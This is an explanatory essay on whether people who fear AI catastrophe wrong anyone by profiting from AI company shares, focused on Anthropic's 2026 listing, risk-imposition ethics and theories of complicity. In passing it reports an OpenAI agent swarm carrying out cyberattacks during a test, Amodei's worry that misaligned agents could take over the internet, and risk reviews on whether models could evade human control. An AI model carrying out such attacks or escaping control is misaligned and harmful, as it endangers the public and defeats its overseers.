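# Ethical objections to profiting from shares in risky AI companies

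## Who owns shares in AI companies while warning about them

Some people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe own shares in the companies that build it. They include founders and employees of those companies, philanthropists who fund AI safety research (work meant to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm), and savers whose pension funds hold technology shares. Critics object that such people help create the danger, gain from it, or cannot warn of it honestly. Earlier critics raised similar objections to owning shares in tobacco firms, arms makers, and companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The AI case is unusual because many of the shareholders agree with their critics about the danger, and a few bought their shares partly because of it.

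A *risk-concerned holder* is a person or foundation that owns shares in an AI company and believes that such companies impose a serious risk on the world. The term does not cover a fund manager who thinks AI is harmless, because that manager may be mistaken but is not knowingly profiting from a danger.

Much of the recent argument concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei and several other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it because they worried about how others were developing AI. Its shares began trading publicly in November 2026, and that week many shareholders who worry about AI's risks became very rich, at least on paper.

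### How people come to hold the shares

The money paid for a share goes to whoever sells it. In a *primary purchase*, the seller is the company, which issues new shares and can spend the money on computers and staff. In a *secondary purchase*, the seller is an existing shareholder. Someone who buys $1,000 of Google shares through a phone app is almost certainly making a secondary purchase, so Google receives none of the $1,000.

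Founders usually get their shares at the start, for little or no money, in return for the idea and the work. Few people do more to bring the company about. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported from Anthropic's filing that each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares. By the time of the listing, each stake was worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026).

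Employees receive shares, or rights to shares, as part of their pay. These grants normally *vest*, meaning they become the employee's property in stages, often over four years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. In exchange for the shares, the company receives labour rather than cash. Employees have few chances to sell until the company lists. In February 2026, Anthropic held a tender offer, an organised sale in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares. The AI news outlet Transformer noted in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that would-be buyers were reportedly struggling to find employees willing to sell. An investor who buys shares from an employee is making a secondary purchase.

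Private investors make primary purchases in funding rounds, where a company sells new shares to venture capital firms, rich individuals and other companies. The rounds are named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on). By May 2026 Anthropic had reached Series H, which raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion. The first rounds are far smaller, but they come when the company has little other money.

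Index funds are the least deliberate way to own shares in AI companies. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, so its savers own a little of each without choosing any. Many of these savers indirectly owned part of Anthropic well before it listed, because their funds held shares in Amazon and Google, which had stakes in it. In June, Fortune (2026) cited estimates that put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens as a percentage, and it put Google's at roughly 14%. A teacher who fears AI and has a pension in an index fund therefore also has a stake in AI companies, though a very small and indirect one.

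### The investors who were already worried

The people Amodei approached for money in early 2021 included Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Tallinn had by then spent years funding efforts to make AI safer, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article on how his investment in Anthropic made him a billionaire. He invested in the first round and has since defended the decision partly by arguing that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere.

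Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested in the same round. Moskovitz is the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety, and was for a time a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reposted part of a New York Times article in which Moskovitz said the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. The couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025.

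FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, bought $500 million of Anthropic shares about a year after the first round. It invested far more than Tallinn or Moskovitz but received non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried's foundation also promised large grants to charities. FTX collapsed in 2022 amid fraud.

All three purchases were of new shares sold by Anthropic, so the money went to the company. They differ in how much say they gave the buyer and how early they were made.

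A person who fears AI can also have a purely financial reason to buy shares in AI companies. *Mission hedging* means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor fights gets worse, so that the donor has more money when it is needed. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran proposed it for foundation endowments. Suppose a foundation that funds AI safety has $100 million, and that slow and fast AI progress are equally likely. If progress is slow, every $1 million of grants does one unit of good. If it is fast, the danger is more pressing and $1 million does three units. A broad mix of shares would grow to $150 million either way, enough for 150 units of good in the slow future and 450 in the fast one, or 300 on average. AI shares would shrink to $80 million in the slow future and grow to $200 million in the fast one, enough for 80 units or 600, which is 340 on average. With AI shares, the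 foundation has less money on average ($140 million against $150 million) but does more good. If grants did no more good in the fast future than in the slow one, the foundation would do less good with AI shares. The plan also fails if the foundation cannot sell the shares in time.

### Anthropic's stock market debut

Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, above the marketed range of $70 to $78. According to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the IPO raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares promised but not yet issued.

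The sum grew when the banks that ran the sale used their option to buy 147 million more shares. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the final total at about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and roughly $2 billion to existing shareholders who sold in the same offering. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares on the same terms to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Investors who bought in the IPO were therefore mostly paying Anthropic itself, while those who bought after trading opened on the Nasdaq the next day paid whoever was selling.

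Anthropic has large uses for the money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, based on the registration document that US law requires before a listing. He also found that the document mentioned existential risk (danger to the survival or future of humanity) only briefly, and that Anthropic was not prepared to slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The document describes the danger in milder terms than Anthropic's founders have used elsewhere.

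Buying shares in Anthropic also brings little power over what the company does. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the founders jointly 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The founders could therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined, even if those shareholders all wanted the company to be more cautious. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can appoint and remove a majority of the board.

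### What the holders have promised to give away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their personal equity in the company to philanthropic causes, a total of $112 billion at the IPO price. However, Canelakes found that the registration document describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not yet settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder could give away as much as 98% of the shares held at the IPO and still have a say in how the special share votes. Amodei has cited the concentration of wealth as a reason for the pledge, arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects.

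About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a separate scheme, in which they pledge shares to charity and the company matches them. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion at a price of $95 a share.

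Anthropic has also set aside an initial 5% of its own shares for a Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in October 2026 in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and the one example Anthropic developed was help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. It owns the fund outright, so the fund is not an independent charity. The company has published no timetable for payouts.

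Before its listing, Anthropic estimated that the fund, the founders' pledges and the employee scheme would together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days later. Canelakes calculated that the fund and the employee scheme alone were worth $12 billion less at $87.64 than at $95. A charity that expects some of this money therefore has reason to hope that Anthropic does well.

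Little of this stock can be sold yet because of *lockups*, agreements that stop existing holders from selling for a set time after a listing so that a rush of sales does not drive down the price. For most holders, the lockup lasts up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, but it could end sooner, once Anthropic has reported its first-quarter results. The founders must wait up to 365 days from November 18, or until the company has reported its third-quarter results for 2027, although they can sell some shares after about 180 days. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before the spring.

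Many wealthy Americans give through a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a sponsoring charity, and this can add a further delay. The donor gives up the shares permanently, normally takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends which charities should get the money. US law sets no minimum that such an account must pay out each year. If an Anthropic engineer moved $5 million of shares into one, the engineer would no longer own them, but a research group working on AI safety might not receive any of the money for a decade.

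The nearest comparison at OpenAI is its foundation. Moskovitz gave money to OpenAI in its early years, when it was a nonprofit, so he received no shares in return. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, was left with about 26% of the company, then worth some $130 billion, and the power to appoint the company's board. The foundation said it would spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society against harms from AI. Most of its wealth depends on a company whose chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

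### The charges and the replies

Critics bring four charges against people who own shares in AI companies while worrying about the risks: complicity, benefiting, moral taint and hypocrisy. On complicity, they argue that shareholders who supply money, work or approval are partly responsible for a wrong the company commits. They also object that shareholders benefit from a danger to other people, whether or not their shares add to it. Those who allege moral taint say that the company's money is tainted, and so are the people and charities that accept it. The charge of hypocrisy is that nobody can sincerely warn against a business while owning part of it and hoping it prospers.

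The holders and their defenders have two main replies. One is that abstaining changes little, since somebody else would buy the shares and the company would build the same systems. The other is that the profits pay for work that reduces the risk, perhaps by more than owning the shares increases it.

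## Whether building risky AI wrongs anyone

Three of the four charges assume that the company does something wrong. If it does not, shareholders have no wrong to take part in or gain from, and their money is not tainted. Only the charge of hypocrisy can hold without this assumption, because it depends on what the shareholder believes. No AI company has yet caused a global catastrophe, so the alleged wrong has to be *risk imposition*, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.

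### When a risk wrongs the people exposed to it

Most people would say that a drunk driver who speeds past a school has wronged the children, even if the car hits nobody. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) reports that many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed. But a sober driver puts the children at risk too, only less. If every risk violated someone's rights, nobody would be allowed to drive a car or light a stove. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate a right (see the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*).

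One obvious way to repair the right against risk imposition is to set a probability threshold, so that a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a child violates the child's rights but a one-in-a-billion chance does not. Another is to let people impose risks as long as they accept a duty to compensate. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the right looks doomed unless someone can explain where the threshold should lie.

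One could instead give up on rights and permit any risk whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms. *Risk Ethics* objects that a large enough gain to one person would then always justify a loss to another, and that endangering a stranger for some gain would count the same as endangering oneself for it.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, takes the middle position that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed. Ordinary driving meets this condition because nearly everyone benefits from roads, and drivers who endanger others are also endangered by them. Drunk driving does not, because pedestrians gain nothing from a system that allows it.

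Building advanced AI struggles to pass this test, partly because most of the people exposed never consented, whereas a smoker at least chose to buy the cigarettes. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service does not consent on anyone else's behalf. Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since a single objector could then stop a bridge from being built, so democracies let voters and their representatives decide instead. But a vote in the US Congress does not give consent for people in Kenya, who would also die in a human extinction. Amodei accepts part of this point, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that society must have a say in how AI is used and that slower progress would give it more time to deliberate.

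The benefits might make up for the lack of consent if everyone exposed got a fair share of them. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If that is right, a patient with an incurable cancer might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe, while a healthy 20-year-old might not. Hansson's test requires an advantage for each of them, so an advantage on average is not enough. The money is also spread very unevenly. An Anthropic founder with a $20 billion stake faces the same chance of extinction as a farmer in Malawi who has no stake.

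Compensation is the usual way to make a dangerous but useful activity acceptable. Endörfer argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that banning such activities would often mean giving up too much, and that a duty to pay for the harm they do is likely to be an important part of any compromise. A chemical company can pay victims' families after an explosion, but after human extinction no one would be left to pay or be paid. A company could in principle pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Divided among 8 billion people, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would come to about $9 each at the IPO price, though Anthropic has not offered it for that purpose.

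### A 0.1% chance and a 10% chance

How much these failings matter depends partly on the size of the risk. Suppose a company's next model has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is then 8 million. At 10%, it is 800 million. Many risk analysts use "risk" to mean this product of probability and harm, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. Now suppose the model would also lead to medical discoveries that save 20 million lives. Judged only by expected lives saved and lost, the company should go ahead at 0.1% and stop at 10%.

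The difference between 8 million and 800 million expected deaths matters, and it is hard to see how anyone could defend a 10% risk to save 20 million lives. But the 0.1% case remains open. Two companies could each impose a 0.1% risk, one after taking every precaution it could and the other after skipping a cheap test that would have made its model safer. The expected deaths are the same, but the second company has been negligent. The expected deaths and lives saved would also stay the same if everyone on Earth had voted for the model, or if the 20 million people saved were all rich enough to pay for the new treatments while everyone else bore only the risk.

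Risks of the same probability can also differ in how abnormal the harm would be, which Smith treats as a separate sense of risk. A careful driver kills someone only if something abnormal happens, such as a brake failure. If someone spins a revolver with a million chambers, one of them loaded, and fires it at a stranger, the chance of death might be no higher, but the loaded chamber is as normal a result as any other. If nobody can explain why a very powerful AI system would stay under human control, then losing control of it would not require anything abnormal, and even a 0.1% chance of that looks more like firing the revolver than driving carefully.

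Expected deaths also leave out everyone who would have been born later. Whether extinction wrongs those people is disputed, because they would never exist.

### What insiders and reviewers estimate

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. His figure is a personal estimate of the risk from AI as a whole and doesn't measure how much Anthropic adds to it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI,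 has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

Estimates of the risk from existing models are much lower. Hubinger called it "low" and worried more about AI that might soon improve itself, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). Anthropic also officially rates the danger from misaligned models, those with goals their developers did not intend, as "low". The rating was "very low" until August, according to a blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had missed. If they did, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

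METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but redacted nothing.

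If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, they will become less safe as they improve, and they are improving quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Most of a shareholder's profits will come from models that do not exist yet, so Hubinger's estimate for the coming decade matters more to the ethics of owning the shares than a rating of July's models.

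All of these figures are judgments. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Hansson observes that the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk for people outside a field. Outsiders also cannot check everything the experts saw. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the material missing from METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to share it because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. It also makes it hard for anyone to give informed consent to the risk.

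### Why the companies build it anyway

Amodei has been among the most vocal advocates of a slowdown. In September he wrote that "building it too fast is reckless", and worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic keeps building anyway.

The argument starts from the claim that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. Many groups, including authoritarian states, can build powerful AI, and if careful developers stay out, less careful ones will still build it. A careful company at the front can also push its rivals to raise their safety standards, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When new recruits say that one of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, Amodei asks them to tell the companies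 they turned down, and says that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei concludes that Anthropic can make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without the company. Stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, given the benefits in medicine and the fight against poverty.

Amodei concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic lowers the total risk depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either. Amodei relies on the company's record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the sacrifices that Amodei lists, including support for a Californian AI safety law, strict filters on biological questions and a delay in releasing the Mythos model. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objects that Anthropic spends heavily on speeding up AI research, and that it dropped a commitment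 to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei says that the company needed the flexibility. But the change weakens Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, since outsiders now have less to hold the company to.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good if careful engineering can solve the problem, and that things look grim for everyone if it cannot. In a later reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

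Other critics reject the premise that somebody will build risky AI regardless. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes companies' incentives, and that a company winning the race should not be trusted to set the pace. This objection is strongest when the worry is competition within the United States, where one law could slow every company at once, and weaker when the worry is China, because an American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would slow American companies, so Anthropic is at least not using its rivals as an excuse to leave the rules unchanged.

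Any company that thinks its rivals are worse can also use this defence, and they cannot all be right. A developer of only average caution that joins the race speeds it up without raising anyone's standards.

Even if Anthropic's defence succeeds, it does not cover everything the company does. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with Anthropic and would be 12% without it. People are then safer because Anthropic exists and can hardly complain that it does. But if Anthropic skipped a precaution that it could easily have taken and that would have lowered the chance to 9%, they can still complain about the extra percentage point of risk.

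### Three views of the company's conduct

One might think that the company acts wrongly because it exposes people to a grave risk without their consent or without adequate precautions. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the day before the IPO. One might instead think that the company acts dangerously but permissibly, because the benefits are large and the precautions reasonable, and that it is up to governments to forbid the risk if it is still too high. Or one might agree with Amodei that the company lowers the total risk.

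| Charge | The company acts wrongly | It acts permissibly but dangerously | It lowers the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicity | Survives against holders who contribute | Fails, as there is no wrong to join | Fails, and funding the company may even do good |
| Benefiting | Survives | Fails as a charge of gaining from a wrong, though holders may owe something to the people in danger | Fails, much as it would against a vaccine maker's shareholders |
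| Moral taint | Survives, if there is such a thing | Fails | Fails |
| Hypocrisy | Survives if the holder agrees that the company acts wrongly | Survives if the holder says that nobody should fund or own such companies | Survives if the holder tells the public that the company makes things worse |

The objections about complicity, benefiting from wrongdoing and taint depend on what the company actually does, while the hypocrisy objection concerns the shareholder's own beliefs and statements. Suppose a donor believes that Anthropic acts wrongly but keeps the shares, and is mistaken about the company. The donor is not complicit in wrongdoing, but has still acted against their conscience.

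A company that lowers the total risk can still commit particular wrongs, and the charges could then apply to those. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. If the company was negligent, its good effect on its rivals does not excuse that.

A shareholder may also think one company acceptable and another reckless. Someone could own Anthropic shares because its safeguards seem good, but refuse to buy shares in a competitor that tests its models less. That choice requires evidence about how each company behaves, and a single accident is weak evidence. The cyberattacks that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out during a test caused concern in September, but Amodei warned against treating them as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including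 at Anthropic. Savers in an index fund cannot choose between the companies, because the fund buys both.

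## Complicity: taking part in another's wrong

Suppose an AI company wrongs the people it endangers. Its shareholders did not train the models or decide how much testing was enough, so critics need a reason to hold them responsible. They usually appeal to *complicity*, which is responsibility for contributing to, or joining in, a wrong that someone else commits.

Philosophers disagree about whether complicity requires contributing to a wrong or only joining in it. On causal accounts, people are complicit only if they did something that helped the wrong along, or could have. Christopher Kutz defends the main rival view in *Complicity* (2000), arguing that taking part in a shared project is enough, even if the project would have gone the same way without them. The difference matters a great deal for someone who buys Anthropic shares on the stock exchange, because the company gets none of the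 money.

### Principals, beneficiaries and bystanders

Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) gives the most detailed causal account of complicity. Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin were partly interested in aid workers who have to supply a warlord to feed the people under him. In a 2017 summary of the book, published under the same title, they define complicity as a supporting contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits.

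People who plan and carry out a wrong together are *co-principals*. Each bears full responsibility for it, which goes beyond complicity. The lookout in a gang of bank robbers is a co-principal even though someone else holds the gun. Anthropic's founders decide what the company builds, so if building it is wrong, calling them complicit understates their responsibility.

A person can benefit from a wrong without being complicit in it. An investor in burglar alarms makes more money when burglaries rise, but does not help any burglar. Merely failing to prevent a wrong is not complicity either. A neighbour who watches a burglary and does nothing may deserve blame, but has not contributed to it. But if the burglars chose the street because they knew this neighbour never calls the police, the neighbour's silence helped them and can count as complicity.

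### Contributing without joining, and joining without contributing

Two invented cases in Bazargan-Forward's *Complicity* (2017) show how accounts of complicity differ. In one, a person with a grudge against a bank sees it being robbed and a patrol car approaching. The person stops the police by pretending to need help, and the robbers escape without learning why. This person contributed to the robbery without joining the robbers in anything. In the other case, a villain asks criminals for donations to hire a hitman and receives hundreds of small sums, which total far more than the job costs. No single donation affected whether the murder happened, yet it is hard to believe that none of the donors is responsible for it.

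Kutz's theory suits the second case. His example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single bomber affected the outcome. *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) explains that, under this theory, people who intentionally take part in a collective act are accountable for what others do in it, whatever difference they make themselves. Taking part requires a *participatory intention*, an intention to do one's own part of a collective act, but it does not require wanting the result. An employee who cares only about the salary can still intend to do a share of the company's work.

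Kutz does not extend this to drivers whose exhaust fumes add to climate change, since they are not trying to pollute together. Lawson thinks this excuses too many people, and would hold accountable anyone who knowingly contributes to a collective harm. As with pollution, nobody is trying to create the danger from AI. A critic who follows Kutz must therefore find a shared goal that the shareholder is helping to advance, such as building and selling ever more powerful models, while one who follows Lawson need only show that the shareholder knowingly adds to the danger.

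Causal accounts have trouble explaining why the donors to the assassination fund are complicit. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, for example, holds that a person must perform a contributing action to be an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin avoid this difficulty by also counting *potential* contributions. On their view, a back-up assassin who never fires is complicit because the first assassin might have missed. The same reasoning can cover the donors, since each donation might have been needed if fewer criminals had paid. Their account is therefore closer to Kutz's than it first looks, though it still doesn't count a contribution that could not have mattered in any realistic case.

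### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Lepora and Goodin hold that blame for complicity depends on four things:

> Pro tanto blameworthiness = a function of (badness of the wrong, responsibility, contribution, shared purpose)

*Pro tanto* means "as far as this goes". A complicit act is always wrong in one respect, but Lepora and Goodin allow that it can be right overall if it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

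The *badness* factor concerns how bad the wrong itself is, not how much blame the wrongdoer deserves. If Sam threatens Jim's wife to force Jim to kill a woman, Jim has a good excuse, but Sam is still complicit in a killing. So even if Anthropic's founders are sincere and deserve little blame, what their investors helped bring about is no less bad.

*Responsibility* requires that the person acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, both that the act could contribute to the other's conduct and that this conduct was wrong. *Contribution* depends on how central the help was, how close it was to the wrong in the causal chain, whether it can be reversed, and how much the person took part in the planning. *Shared purpose* is the extent to which the person shares the wrongdoer's wrongful aims.

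The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the arithmetic:

> Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller forced at gunpoint to open the vault scores 0 for responsibility and therefore 0 for blame. Suppose two people invest the same sum in a new AI company, both knowing the danger. On a scale from 0 to 1, each scores 1 for responsibility, 0.8 for badness and 0.1 for contribution. If one rejects the company's aims, that investor scores 0 for shared purpose and 0.08 for blame. If the other half shares those aims, the scores are 0.5 for shared purpose and 0.58 for blame.

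These made-up numbers illustrate how rejecting the aim can remove most but not all of the blame. But the formula doesn't multiply shared purpose by contribution, so an enthusiast who buys one share could score worse than a reluctant investor who puts in $100 million. That result is hard to accept, which is a reason to use the four factors as a checklist and not rely too heavily on the totals.

Shareholders who are concerned about AI risk bear more responsibility than most. Someone who has spent ten years warning about AI cannot say, as most shareholders can, that they did not know what the company was doing or did not realise it was dangerous.

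### The charge against shareholders

Critics have made the charge of complicity most fiercely against people who believe AI is dangerous and join the companies anyway. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, announced a move to Anthropic. Holly Elmore, a campaigner with PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, publicly accused Carlsmith of "selling out", as Elmore recalls in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*. In a farewell post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), Elmore told readers they should be ashamed of their complicity in technology that could end the world. Elmore would no longer be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, or go to parties and be nice to people who, in Elmore's view,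 were betraying humanity. Some readers objected that they themselves donated to PauseAI.

This accusation is partly aimed at people who neither work for the companies nor own shares in them, but are friendly with those who do. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists "consorting" with wrongdoers among the relationships that are not complicity unless they contribute to the wrong. These friendships may contribute, because AI companies compete hard for researchers, and a researcher may find it easier to take a job that friends in AI safety approve of.

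Elmore is not alone in breaking with the company. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic is losing allies who helped to make it what it is. But much of the criticism, such as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), is aimed at the company's own conduct. To reach the shareholders as well, a critic needs something like this argument:

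1. A company that builds risky AI wrongs the people it endangers.
2. Anyone who knowingly contributes to a wrong, or knowingly joins the project that commits it, is complicit.
3. People who acquire or keep the company's shares contribute to the wrong or join the project.
4. Risk-concerned holders know about the danger.
5. So risk-concerned holders are complicit, and deserve blame unless they have a good excuse or justification.

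The first premise depends on the size of the risk, consent and precautions. The fourth is true by definition if it only requires knowing about the danger, but knowing that something is dangerous isn't the same as knowing that it is wrong. An investor who thinks Anthropic lowers the total risk doesn't believe there is a wrong to contribute to, so the critic has to show that the investor should have known there was one. Owning shares causes special difficulty for the third premise, because shareholders differ so much in what they do for the company.

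### Whether shareholders join the company

Kutz's chapter *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* (2000), which opens with the words "Participation means implication", argues that shareholders take part in the company but are accountable only for repair. Kutz writes that stockholders "have done nothing wrong by purchasing stock", in a passage quoted in Magdalena Smith's *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?* (2014). On his view, if the company causes an accident and cannot pay the victims, the shareholders should make up the difference in proportion to their holdings. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the shortfall, although the law normally protects shareholders from such debts.

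This conclusion is weaker than critics want. It means shareholders owe compensation but aren't to blame, and after human extinction nobody would be left to compensate. However, Kutz was discussing accidents and ordinary investors. It's not clear that the same leniency should apply to someone who buys shares in a company they expect to endanger everyone.

Magdalena Smith argues that even Kutz's mild verdict is too harsh. Most people own shares through funds, and many who buy directly want to spread their risks or follow a price trend. Smith guesses that under a quarter of investors look at a company's plans. On this view, most investors are taking part in the stock market, and are responsible for any gains they make from wrongdoing but not for the wrongdoing itself. This is convincing for pension savers, but much less so for an investor who discussed Anthropic's plans with its founders before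 investing.

In *Stakeholder Duties*, Sandbu (2012) gives a different reason to think that shareholders are complicit. In his example, a burglar sells tradable slips, each good for a share of the loot. Someone who buys a one-cent slip from an earlier buyer has not helped the burglar, and may only hope to resell it. Sandbu thinks there is still something wrong with the purchase, because the burglar is now burgling partly on the buyer's behalf. Companies work in a similar way. The people who set one up authorise its managers to act for them, and whoever later buys the shares takes their place. They need not know what the managers will do, just as someone can agree to go on holiday wherever a companion chooses. Sandbu holds lenders less responsible than shareholders because lenders have only a contract with the company. Norway, whose state fund has its own complicity rule, nevertheless decided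 to treat both groups alike.

This account fits Anthropic badly because the founders' special share left someone who bought ordinary shares in November 2026 with hardly any authority to delegate. Bazargan-Forward, who also bases some complicity on authorising others to act, treats the authorising relationship as a matter of degree. It is stronger if both sides see one as acting on the other's behalf, if they have a formal agreement, and if more is at stake. For Anthropic's small shareholders, that shared understanding is weak, but the stakes are very high.

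### Five kinds of holder

The table applies the three accounts to holders who know the danger and reject the company's aim. It assumes that the company acts wrongly.

| Holder | What the company gets | Lepora and Goodin | Kutz | Sandbu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investor | Cash when it has little, and a good name | Complicit | Takes part, but owes repair rather than deserving blame | Complicit while holding the shares |
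| Employee paid in shares | Labour | Complicit, or a co-principal if close to the decisions | Takes part, to a degree that depends on the job | Complicit as a shareholder too |
| Buyer of listed shares | No money, at most a slightly higher share price | Barely complicit | Takes part, owes repair | Complicit, with powerlessness as a partial excuse |
| Index-fund saver | The same, in tiny amounts | Barely complicit, if at all | Takes part through the fund manager, owes repair | Complicit in principle, with strong excuses |
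| Foundation given shares | Usually nothing | Not complicit unless accepting the shares helps the company | Owes repair while it holds them | Complicit while it keeps them |

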